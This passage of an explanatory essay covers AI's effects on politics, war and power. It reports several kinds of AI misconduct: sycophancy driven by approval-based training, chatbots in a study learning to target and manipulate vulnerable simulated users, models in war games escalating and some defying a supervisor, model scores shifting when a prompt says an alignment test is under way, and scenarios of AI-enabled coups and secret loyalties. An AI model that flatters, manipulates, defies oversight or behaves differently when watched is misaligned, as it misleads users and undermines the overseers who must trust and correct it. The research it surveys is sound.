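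It is also unclear how far the conservative slant was unintended. Gauthier and colleagues note that such effects depend on the preferences of a platform's owner, and Elon Musk had bought Twitter the year before. But earlier research found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content under its previous owners. A feed's effects may also vary over time. In a simulation based on retweets in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), the chronological feed lowered engagement on average but raised it in about a third of months.

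### From changed opinions to damaged institutions

These experiments measured changes in opinions and feelings over days or months. Russell's claim that feeds caused the collapse of democratic institutions is an inference from such changes. It may be partly right, but no experiment of this kind could confirm it.

An experiment changes the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stay the same. If politicians write angrier posts because the algorithm spreads them further, or newspapers rewrite their headlines to suit the feed, both the treatment and control groups are exposed to the change, so comparing them would not reveal its effect. The experiments may therefore understate what feeds have done to politics as a whole. They may also overstate it, since attentive, paid participants probably react more than people who rarely open the app.

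Experiments in which people leave a platform altogether remove more of its influence at once. Gauthier and colleagues cite one from 2018 in which leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. In another, during the 2020 election, leaving Facebook reduced reported support for Trump, but by too little to meet the researchers' own threshold for significance.

### How approval trains a chatbot to flatter

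Chatbots have a similar problem, though their measure of success is different. Developers commonly ask people to compare two answers, train a second model to predict which one they prefer, and then train the chatbot to give answers that score well on that model. If people prefer being told they are right, the chatbot learns to agree with them, which researchers call sycophancy.

A slight preference among raters can produce a strong habit. Suppose people choose a flattering answer over an honest correction 55% of the time. In the usual model of such choices, the flattering answer then has a score advantage of $\Delta = \ln(0.55/0.45) \approx 0.2$. If the chatbot was at first equally likely to give either answer, ideal training would change the odds to

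$$\frac{P(\text{flatter})}{P(\text{correct})} = e^{\Delta/\beta},$$

where a smaller $\beta$ lets training move the chatbot further from its starting point. With $\beta = 0.05$, it flatters about 98% of the time, even though 45% of the raters' choices favoured honesty.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that five chatbots flattered their users across a range of tasks. Both people and the models that predict their preferences sometimes chose a well-written flattering answer over a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it noticeably sycophantic. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

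Training chatbots to win users' approval can also reward manipulation. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes chatbots trained on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the chatbots learned to recognise and target them while behaving normally with the rest. A company that checked only average behaviour could easily miss this. As with feeds, the evidence comes from simulated people.

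A chatbot that flatters users by agreeing with them could make the left more left-wing and the right more right-wing. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists support for users' existing political views as one of several behaviors researchers have called sycophancy. Others include accepting factual errors and taking a user's side in a quarrel, so a finding about one behavior may not apply to another.

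Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave sycophantic AI advice to 1,500 people in 30 decision settings. The advice narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions, rather than widening it. An invented example shows how this can happen. Two people want to spend 30% and 70% of a budget on roads. A neutral adviser would tell both 50%, but a flattering one tells them 45% and 55%. If each person moves halfway towards the flattering advice, they end at 37.5% and 62.5%. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 25, though neutral advice would have shrunk it to 20.

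Flattery therefore weakened the advice in this example without reversing its effect. Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that people allow for flattery on average but still react when an answer is a little more flattering. Politics could be different, because a chatbot that only praises a user's opinion may offer no useful information to offset the flattery.

### Biased suggestions and slanted models

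A chatbot can also favour the same side with every user. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences, which the researchers had secretly set to favour one side. These people were about twice as likely to argue for the assistant's side as people who wrote alone. In a survey afterwards, their own opinions had shifted the same way. Many did not notice that the assistant was biased.

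Some of this may be laziness, since accepting a suggestion is easier than writing a sentence. But the survey offered no suggestions, so laziness doesn't explain why people's answers changed. Perhaps people come to believe what they have just written.

Fisher and colleagues (2025) tested political slant more directly in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss little-known political topics with a chatbot or use it to divide a city's budget. People who got a liberal or conservative chatbot moved towards its position, even when it opposed their own party. People who said they knew more about AI were somewhat less affected.

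These effects are much easier to detect than those of the eight-week covert campaign by Velez and colleagues, probably because people received the slanted advice while working on the question it concerned. In both experiments, however, the researchers chose the slant and the subject, and measured opinions almost immediately. The experiments show how a slanted model can affect a person's answer, but they don't show how many people use slanted models or whether the effect lasts until an election.

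### Chatbots as voting advisers

Ordinary commercial chatbots have given slanted voting advice. Before the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four well-known chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two online tools that match voters' views to parties' positions (*AP warns*, 2025). In more than 56% of cases, the chatbots' top choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA. For one chatbot, the figure was more than 80%.

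The chatbots put smaller and more centrist parties at a disadvantage. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) reports that they hardly ever recommended some of these parties, including the Christian Democrats, even to voters whose positions matched the party's perfectly. There is no sign that any company intended this. The chatbots may have relied on a rough division between left and right and named the party on each side that appeared most in their training data, but the test did not establish the cause.

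The authority measured what the chatbots advised, not how people voted. In the election, the two parties the chatbots recommended most both lost seats, and D66, a centrist party they rarely recommended, came first. As with the AI ads in the American midterms, this result makes a large effect unlikely but cannot rule out a small one. Few voters may have asked for advice. In a Dutch survey reported by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, 84% of people aged 55 and over said they were unlikely to use AI for political advice.

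Euronews (2025) quotes a representative of the authority, van der Burgt, who wants chatbots to refuse to give voting advice, as they refuse to help with improvised weapons. This would prevent bad recommendations, but the refusals would need a limit, because a chatbot that avoided every question about parties would withhold useful facts, such as which ones support a carbon tax. Referring voters to a tested tool that matches them with parties would solve much of this problem in countries that have one.

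### Many voters, few models

A friend who gives bad voting advice misleads a few people, and other people's friends will often be wrong in the opposite direction. A popular chatbot repeats its mistake to everyone who asks. Suppose each adviser pushes people to the left or right by a random amount, typically $\sigma$ points. If voters divide equally among $K$ advisers, the typical size of the overall push is

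$$\sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the advisers' biases.

With $\sigma = 2$, ten thousand independent friends produce an overall push of only 0.02 points, while four independent chatbots produce 1 point. If the chatbots' biases have a correlation of 0.5, the push rises to about 1.6 points, and adding more similar chatbots would never bring it below 1.4. Competition between companies therefore offers only weak protection if they train on much the same text and with much the same methods. In the Dutch test, the chatbots tended to favour the same two parties, which suggests that their biases are far from independent.

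The arithmetic shows how a shared bias could affect an election, but researchers have not measured such an effect. Getting advice from a few models also has an advantage over getting it from friends, because when auditors find a slant in a popular model, its developer can correct the advice for millions of people at once.

### Correcting false beliefs

Chatbots can also make people's beliefs more accurate. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group discussed something unrelated. Belief in the chosen theory fell by about 20% on average, and about a quarter of the believers no longer thought it was more likely true than false.

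The effect was undiminished two months later, which is unusual given how quickly the effects in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments faded. It may have lasted because the chatbot gave people specific answers to their own reasons for believing the theory, and they could recall those answers whenever the theory came up again. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the chatbot's claims and rated 99.2% of them true and none false.

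Disagreement may also reduce hostility. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), Democrats and Republicans talked to a chatbot that sometimes defied their expectations by disagreeing with them from their own side or agreeing with them from the other. Such conversations reduced polarisation.

In the conspiracy experiment, people agreed to take part and the researchers told the model to argue with them. Training a commercial chatbot on user approval can reward it for agreeing instead, because believers may well give lower ratings to answers that contradict them. Whether chatbots correct people in everyday use depends largely on how much weight developers give to accuracy when users would rather hear that they are right.

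## How AI can raise the risk of war and weaken checks on power

Slanted chatbots can change what voters want from their government, and AI could also make governments more willing to attack one another or repress their own citizens. A state that can use AI to find a rival's nuclear weapons has a reason to consider destroying them. AI could do the work of some soldiers and officials, which would make a government less dependent on people who might refuse its orders. These risks are structural, because they would exist even if every AI system worked as its makers intended.

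### Second strikes and the fear of being hit first

Nuclear deterrence depends on a state's ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own, known as a second strike. While both sides have this ability, attacking first is suicidal. States protect it by making some of their weapons hard to find or destroy. The United States has missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, as well as bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone, while Russia and China also move missiles on large trucks. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and the former White House official Nikita Lalwani described these arrangements in an interview with 80,000 Hours.

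Zwetsloot and Dafoe warned that AI might expose such weapons, but added that the plausibility of this scenario "remains to be seen". A year earlier, the research organisation RAND had concluded that even a modest improvement in tracking from AI might substantially undermine a state's sense of security, according to Government Executive (2018).

An invented example shows why. A defensive state in a crisis would rather have no war at all. Being struck would cost it 10, and striking first would cost it 4, since some of the enemy's weapons would survive and hit back. If it puts the chance of an attack at $p$, waiting costs it $10p$ on average. Striking first looks better once

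$$10p > 4, \quad \text{that is,} \quad p > 0.4.$$

Better tracking lets the state destroy more of the enemy's weapons at the outset. If this cuts the loss from striking first to 2, the threshold for striking falls to a 20% chance of being attacked. A state that puts that chance at 30% would have waited before but now strikes, although neither side has become more hostile.

The rival can do the same calculation and see that its opponent now needs less provocation to strike, so it has more reason to expect an attack. Its own threshold may fall too, even if it has no AI. Suppose it would now lose 16 if struck, because it would have no weapons left to resist further demands. Its threshold then drops from 40% to 25%.

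The example leaves out a frightened government's other options, such as dispersing its forces, warning its rival or negotiating. Its leaders also don't know $p$, and most would hesitate to kill millions of people because of an estimate. Finally, the example treats the loss from striking first as fixed, when it depends on whether the strike destroys all its targets.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for this gamble when a state attacks for gain and not out of fear. Let $\pi$ be the chance that the strike destroys every weapon the rival could retaliate with, $D$ the damage from retaliation, and $I$ the cost of the attack itself. Attacking pays only if victory is worth more than

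$$V^* = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{\pi}.$$

Suppose $D$ is 100, $I$ is 1, and the rival has ten submarines for a second strike. If the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, its chance of destroying all ten is only about 60%, and victory would have to be worth 69 to justify an attack. At 99% for each submarine, the chance rises to 90% and the required value falls to about 12. Tracking therefore has to be nearly perfect before an attack becomes attractive. However, this calculation assumes that the attacker's chances against each submarine are independent, and a breakthrough in detection could expose all ten at once.

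### Whether AI could find the weapons

Submarines are probably the hardest target. Winter-Levy points out that an attacker would have to search tens of millions of square miles of ocean, that seawater blocks radar, and that modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide. AI could help find them by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite images of wakes. A defender could jam the sensors or play submarine recordings underwater. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

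AI is better suited to finding missile trucks, because satellites and other sensors already collect more data than analysts can study. If AI narrows the area where a truck might be, an attacker also needs fewer warheads to destroy it. But countermeasures such as netting over roads and decoy trucks are cheap, so a defender does not need AI as good as the attacker's.

An attacker could also try to shoot down the few missiles that survive. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a defence system that would cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's long-range missiles, but not Russia's.

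Winter-Levy is less certain about cyberattacks on the networks that carry warnings and launch orders. AISI's December 2026 results, published after the interview, give more reason to worry. But an attacker can't rehearse on a rival's real network without risking discovery, and even cutting a government off from its forces might not prevent retaliation. British submarines, for example, carry a letter in which the prime minister may have ordered the commander to fire if an attack has destroyed the country.

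These defences take years to build. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its first Columbia-class missile submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads typically take a decade. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that AI-assisted research could upset deterrence by the mid-2030s. Lalwani agrees that very fast progress could change the outlook.

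The Cold War offers a partial precedent. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the Soviet Union was slow to make its submarines quieter, and the US Navy became good at tracking them, though never good enough to disarm the Soviet Union. Such a weakness can evidently last for years, but better tracking still falls far short of making a first strike safe.

States may react dangerously even if a disarming strike remains impossible. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the less a state trusts its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, the more likely it is to use AI in risky ways. It might automate its early warning, or let lower-ranking commanders launch without waiting for orders. In 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a malfunction. An AI warning system would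 have to learn mostly from simulated attacks, and an officer who trusted it too much might not question a false alarm. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that as states move closer to hair-trigger alert, they have to act on the possibility of an attack even when the signs are increasingly ambiguous.

Militaries test their systems strictly, and leaders want to keep nuclear decisions in their own hands. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) suggests that states could also negotiate to keep one another's retaliatory forces viable. For now, an arms race and oversensitive warning systems seem more realistic dangers than a successful disarming strike.

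### Language models in simulated crises

A government might also ask an AI system for advice during a crisis. Researchers have let language models make the decisions themselves to test how they would act.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had a language model control eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each country could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times from each of three starting situations, and did not tell the models that the world was simulated.

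All five models escalated at first, and all tended to build up their militaries, even when the simulation began without a conflict. Nuclear attacks made up roughly 0.2% of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one. A version of GPT-4 without safety training launched them in about 7% of its actions, once giving the reason "We have it! Let's use it." These models are now obsolete, but the gap between the two versions of GPT-4 suggests that safety training matters a great deal, though it may not be enough. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 later models, some of which launched nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands.

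In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then privately chose one of 30 actions, which did not have to match the announcement. Occasionally an accident made an action more extreme than the model had chosen, and only that model was told it was an accident.

| Model | Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use | Games in which it reached strategic nuclear threats | All-out nuclear war |
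|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | Chose it once |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | Twice, both by accident |

(Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for the battlefield, while strategic ones threaten a whole country.)

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Nuclear threats and attacks led the opponent to de-escalate only a quarter of the time, and no model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline but in every game with one, so a safety test without deadlines would have made it seem restrained.

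The rules of the game explain some of the aggression. On each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that conceded therefore lost territory. Civilian deaths did not affect who won. The models were also told that one of the two leaders was unpredictable and had a high tolerance for risk. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in every finding.

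*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked models for advice without giving them a game to win, and they were much more cautious. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, with real countries as the decision-makers. Eight models answered every question five times, giving about 380,000 responses. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers on escalation, but recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

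The answers were also inconsistent. All five answers matched on only 43% of escalation questions, and on 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers but not in others. An official who asks once could get advice that the same model would contradict if asked again. Models also chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31% of answers when advising North Korea but in 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that this gap may reflect real differences in strategy rather than bias. They had no human answers for comparison, and their questions left out options such as private talks or consulting allies.

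Small changes in wording can also have large effects on models' answers. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7, but it fell to 7.3 when the prompt began by saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values, and the score fell for all 20 models. The chance of success had the most influence on 17 models without that sentence, and civilian casualties had the most influence on 12 models with it. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested the effect of language in a fictional conflict over a resource called "oranium". According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

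These numbers are a poor basis for predicting how states will behave, because human advisers and leaders can reject what a model recommends. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have also said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls this principle necessary but insufficient, because states have not agreed on definitions or ways to hold one another to it. Even when a leader formally makes the decision, AI may have written the assessment and the list of options. The experiments are better evidence about the quality of AI advice, which so far depends too much on how and how often someone asks for it.

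### How AI could make a coup easier

"Even dictators rely on others to maintain their power", according to the summary of *AI-enabled coups*. Rulers need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and taxpayers to fund the government. Any of these people can refuse, which limits what a ruler can do even where elections and courts have failed.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this check if it surpasses top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, cyberattacks and other skills useful for seizing power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state. A developer could build a secret loyalty into systems that the army later adopts. A few people could also keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to outmanoeuvre everyone else. Davidson and colleagues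 think this could happen even in established democracies.

The number of people a plot needs makes a large difference to its chances. Suppose each person who learns of a plot has a 2% chance of reporting it. If the plot needs 200 people, the chance that nobody reports it is

$$0.98^{200} \approx 1.8\%.$$

If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, the chance that it stays secret rises to about 82%. Real conspirators influence one another and choose people they trust, so the exact numbers are unreliable. But a plotter who needs fewer people can also be more selective.

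To seize power with AI, a group would have to hold government buildings and control crowds, which would take many robots or armed drones if soldiers refused to help. Rival groups would also have AI and could use it to expose or resist the plot. Even if the attack succeeded, the new rulers would need officials, companies and foreign governments to deal with them, unless AI could replace much of that cooperation too. Of the items on Davidson and colleagues' list, AI has advanced furthest in cyberattacks as of late 2026, but hacking alone does not give anyone control of a country.

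The AI would also have to obey, and developers can train models to refuse unlawful orders. Some of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack refused to join in. But copies of the same model will tend to refuse or obey together, unlike soldiers, who differ from one another. If an army relied on one model, the check that thousands of soldiers now provide would depend on how a few people had trained it. Buying AI from several independent suppliers would reduce this danger, and Davidson and colleagues recommend it for critical government systems. They also recommend that outsiders audit models for secret loyalties and that several groups have access to the most advanced AI.

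In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter pointed out that a successful coup would be evidence that people can control advanced AI, since the systems would have given power to the person who asked for it. The commenter also thought a coup attempt would make it very easy for AI to take power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust their AI systems and could not easily use other people to keep those systems in check.

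### How people could lose influence without a coup

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence through many ordinary decisions to use AI, even if nobody plans to seize power and AI's abilities improve without any single leap.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people to function. A company that cannot find workers has to offer better pay, and a government that relies on taxpayers has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. Companies and governments replace people when AI does the same work better or more cheaply, and those that hold back risk falling behind. As people become less necessary, their strikes, purchases and protests have less influence. Losing influence in one area can then cost them influence in another, for example if companies that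 no longer need workers spend their profits on lobbying for laws that favour automation. Kulveit and colleagues think this process could end in an existential catastrophe.

Taxes illustrate how workers could lose bargaining power. Suppose a government raises 100 units of revenue, 70 of them from taxes on wages. If half of all workers refuse to pay, it loses 35 units and probably has to negotiate. If AI companies later provide most of the revenue and taxes on wages provide only 10 units, the same protest costs the government 5 units. It can then ignore the workers but has to listen to the companies.

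The weakest step in the argument is the inference that people who lose bargaining power will also lose their rights. Pensioners in most democracies do little paid work, yet they have a lot of political influence because they vote. Laws and customs can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But pensioners live among working people who care about them and expect to grow old themselves, so their position may not show what would happen if almost nobody's work were needed.

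Oil wealth is a closer comparison, since it also lets a government manage without taxing most of its citizens. Many oil-rich states are authoritarian, but Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when citizens lose one kind of bargaining power. It is weaker evidence that they can survive when citizens lose several at once, because Norway still needs its citizens as soldiers, officials and workers.

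*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including that of Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. This assumption is questionable because people who are losing their jobs and influence still have votes for much of the process, and could use them to slow the adoption of AI. Unrest or war could also disrupt the investment and chip supplies that AI depends on. Such an interruption might be violent, but it could stop the process before people lost the power to reverse it.

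Kulveit and colleagues call for more research and data collection. Useful measures would include the share of tax revenue that comes from wages and the number of people a government needs to enforce its decisions. A fall in either would not prove that people were losing control, since governments also save labour for ordinary reasons. It would be more worrying if public opinion were also having less and less effect on policy.

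## The case for regulating before harm is observed

No state has used AI to disarm a rival, and no government has stopped depending on its taxpayers, so a government that responds only to observed harm would not yet act on either risk. People who want governments to act anyway argue that evidence arrives late, that technologies become hard to change, that developers do not pay for all the damage they cause, that rare disasters give little warning, and that institutions take years to build. These arguments are largely independent, and they support different rules.

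### Evidence comes late

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". AI's abilities change within months, but researchers need longer to collect and assess evidence of its effects. A government that acts early on weak evidence may adopt rules that fail or do harm, but waiting for strong evidence may leave people unprotected.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that waiting for evidence can also prevent it from emerging. Companies hold much of the evidence and have reasons not to share it. After Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users in early 2023, Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on the decisions that led to it. The paper also quotes legal advice that warns companies against recording dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use an engineer's worried email in court.

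Missing evidence is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose a regulator puts the chance that a model is dangerous at $p$, and existing monitoring would reveal the danger with probability $d$. If nothing comes to light, the chance that the model is dangerous becomes

$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)}.$$

A lack of evidence of danger is reassuring only if monitoring would probably have found it. If $p$ is 20% and monitoring would detect 90% of dangers, finding no evidence lowers the chance to 2.4%. If monitoring would detect only 10%, the chance is still 18%.

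Studies in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer, and tobacco companies confirmed the danger in their own research. In public, they defended themselves by stressing that the evidence was uncertain and supporting organisations that called for more studies, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert review for the state's governor. The first American rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on cigarette packets. A legal settlement in 1998 committed the companies to payments estimated at $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years.

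Casper and colleagues see the same pattern in later debates about acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. They quote Fred Singer, an opponent of climate action, who wrote in 1990 that the science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action". They compare this with a 2024 letter in which members of Congress criticised a California AI safety bill for emphasising "hypothetical risks". The governor vetoed the bill.

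The comparison of AI with tobacco and fossil fuels is partly unfair. Smoking and fossil fuels did turn out to be harmful, so earlier demands for more evidence now look like excuses. The same demands were reasonable in cases where the feared harm turned out not to exist, but few people remember them. Tobacco companies also hid evidence they had, while little evidence exists for some of the dangers of AI. *The California Report* itself cautions that AI companies may not share the tobacco industry's motives.

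Casper and colleagues' best reply is to distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring printed nutrition facts is process regulation. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce reporting requirements sooner, because reports supply the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures, including a register of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

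This reply works whether or not the feared danger is real. A duty to report incidents would also have helped in 2026, when Google disclosed only after a newspaper approached it that its Gemini model had entered three companies' websites. Casper and colleagues are a little optimistic about the burden on developers, though. They are probably right that registering a model takes little effort, but an independent assessment takes skilled staff and time. If a developer has to finish one before release, the duty starts to work like a restriction.

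### Technologies become entrenched

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people can see the need, the technology is so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, a law review article on large-scale risks from AI, Noam Kolt (2024) describes this dilemma as an enduring challenge for regulators. If the dilemma applies to AI, a government that waits until the harm is clear may no longer be able to do much about it.

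The historical cases that Gans collects give this argument mixed support.

| Technology | Harm | Alternative | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorofluorocarbons such as freon | Ozone loss | Hydrofluorocarbons | Regulation forced a switch |
| Leaded petrol | Lead pollution | Unleaded petrol | Regulation forced a switch |
| Petrol cars | Air pollution | Electric cars | Little switching until recently |
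| Light-water reactors | Safety concerns | Heavy-water reactors | Light water stayed dominant; Canada is an exception |

Governments managed to replace chlorofluorocarbons and leaded petrol even though both were very widely used. Gans notes that regulation encouraged research on the alternatives before it encouraged people to adopt them. These cases seem to differ from the other two in how much else had to change. Unleaded petrol could be sold at the same filling stations, and a refrigerator with a new coolant plugged into the same socket. Electric cars, which had competed with petrol cars at the start of the twentieth century, needed better batteries and places to charge them. Even a successful switch can come late. Americans had used leaded petrol for about fifty years before their government began to phase it out.

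The early internet is a closer comparison with AI. Its designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another, and researchers were writing about computer security problems by 1976. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It spread out of his control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but *The California Report* explains that the weaknesses remained and a commercial internet grew on top of them.

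Some AI systems are easier to change than the internet. A developer can retrain or withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Bengio and colleagues add that many products in health care, finance and education depend on a small number of models, so repairing a fault after release can disrupt all of them. Collingridge's dilemma therefore applies most strongly to open-weight models and to models that many products depend on.

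Governments can also entrench the wrong technology by acting early. When the US military backed light-water reactors and the early internet, it chose early and with little information, and others were left with the results. Neither choice was regulation, but an early safety rule could have the same effect if it favoured one way of building AI and researchers later found a safer one.

Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, reply that Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome and favoured rules that adapt to new evidence. They see the European Union's AI Act as an example, partly because it lets companies test systems under a regulator's supervision before selling them. Kolt, who studied a draft of the same law, found its procedure for updating the list of high-risk uses cumbersome and brittle. Promising to revise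 a rule is easier than creating a process that does so quickly. A legislature can also reduce the danger of a wrong choice by funding research on several alternatives, without knowing which is best.

### Developers do not pay for all the harm

If an AI tool writes a program with a security flaw, and attackers exploit it to steal from the program's customers, the tool's developer may lose nothing. Kolt uses a similar example to explain why harm from AI is often an externality. Customers may struggle to trace the flaw to the tool, and a court may blame the programmer who failed to check the code. Each customer may also lose too little to justify a lawsuit, even if their combined losses are large.

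The damage may also be more than the developer can pay. A company worth $10 billion might plan a release with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $100 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on a safeguard, even one that would remove the danger completely.

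Competition can make companies less careful than they want to be. Suppose two companies share a market worth 100 and can either test their models for another three months or rush to release them. Testing costs 5, and an untested release costs the company 20 on average in lawsuits and lost reputation. They split the market equally if they make the same choice, but if only one tests, its rival takes 70. One company's profit is then:

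| Its choice | If the rival tests | If the rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 45 | 25 |
| Rush | 50 | 30 |

Each company earns more by rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush and earn 30 each. Each would have earned 45 if both had tested. A rule that required testing would therefore raise both companies' profits and benefit everyone else. This is one reason a company might sincerely ask for a rule that it does not follow voluntarily.

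In practice, companies do not always rush. OpenAI delayed some training after the attack on Hugging Face, and several developers added safeguards against biological misuse before anyone had shown they were necessary. But Uber's engineers switched off their car's emergency brake partly because of competition. Competition makes it harder for companies to be cautious, but how much caution a company gives up depends on its leaders and on how closely others are watching.

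An economist could accept all this and still prefer liability, because it makes companies pay the costs they now ignore. In the example above, raising the cost of an untested release from 20 to 30 would make testing the better choice for both companies. Liability also lets companies go ahead when the benefits are large enough, which is why Gans's model often favours it over an early ban.

Liability works only if victims can identify the company responsible and that company can pay. Anthropic could trace the false police tip to its own model and could have compensated anyone it harmed, so that case gives little reason for an early restriction. The trillion-dollar disaster gives a stronger reason because the company could not pay for the damage. Compulsory insurance would help if the damage somewhat exceeded a company's assets, but Kolt points out that some losses may be too large for any insurer.

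Neither liability nor early regulation stops a race with companies the law does not cover. Bengio and colleagues note that governments, like companies, face a trade-off between safety and speed, particularly if they believe other countries are not being careful. A national rule can still protect people from harm by domestic companies, but its effect on the race depends on how many leading developers it covers.

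### Rare disasters give little warning

The writer Nassim Taleb uses "black swan" to mean an event with extreme effects that is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards, such as the 2008 financial crisis. Kolt expects AI to cause some black swans. New abilities can appear suddenly, as they did in AISI's hacking tests in 2026, and a fault in one general-purpose model can spread to every product built on it.

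If a government waits for a small disaster before regulating, a large one may come first. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after nine successful launches had made engineers too confident. Even if each launch had a 28% chance of disaster, there would be about a 5% chance of nine successes in a row, so those launches were weak evidence of safety. A good record is even weaker evidence against rarer disasters. If the chance of a disaster is 0.1% a year, there is a 98% chance that 20 years will pass without one.

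Better evidence of a danger may also arrive after the best time to act. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare this to a pandemic. If 100 people have a disease and the number doubles every three days, 12,800 have it three weeks later. Officials know much more about the disease by then, but closing the borders no longer contains it, so the case for closing them is weaker.

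Many governments deal with such dangers through the precautionary principle, which has several versions. The 1992 Rio Declaration, an international agreement, states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The 1998 Wingspread Declaration, issued by a group of scientists, officials and activists, is stronger because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the risky activity.

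Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the precautionary principle, combined with the human right to life, already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. They acknowledge that scientists disagree about whether the danger exists and that lawyers still debate the exact content of the principle. Given that legal debate, other lawyers may well reject the duty they propose.

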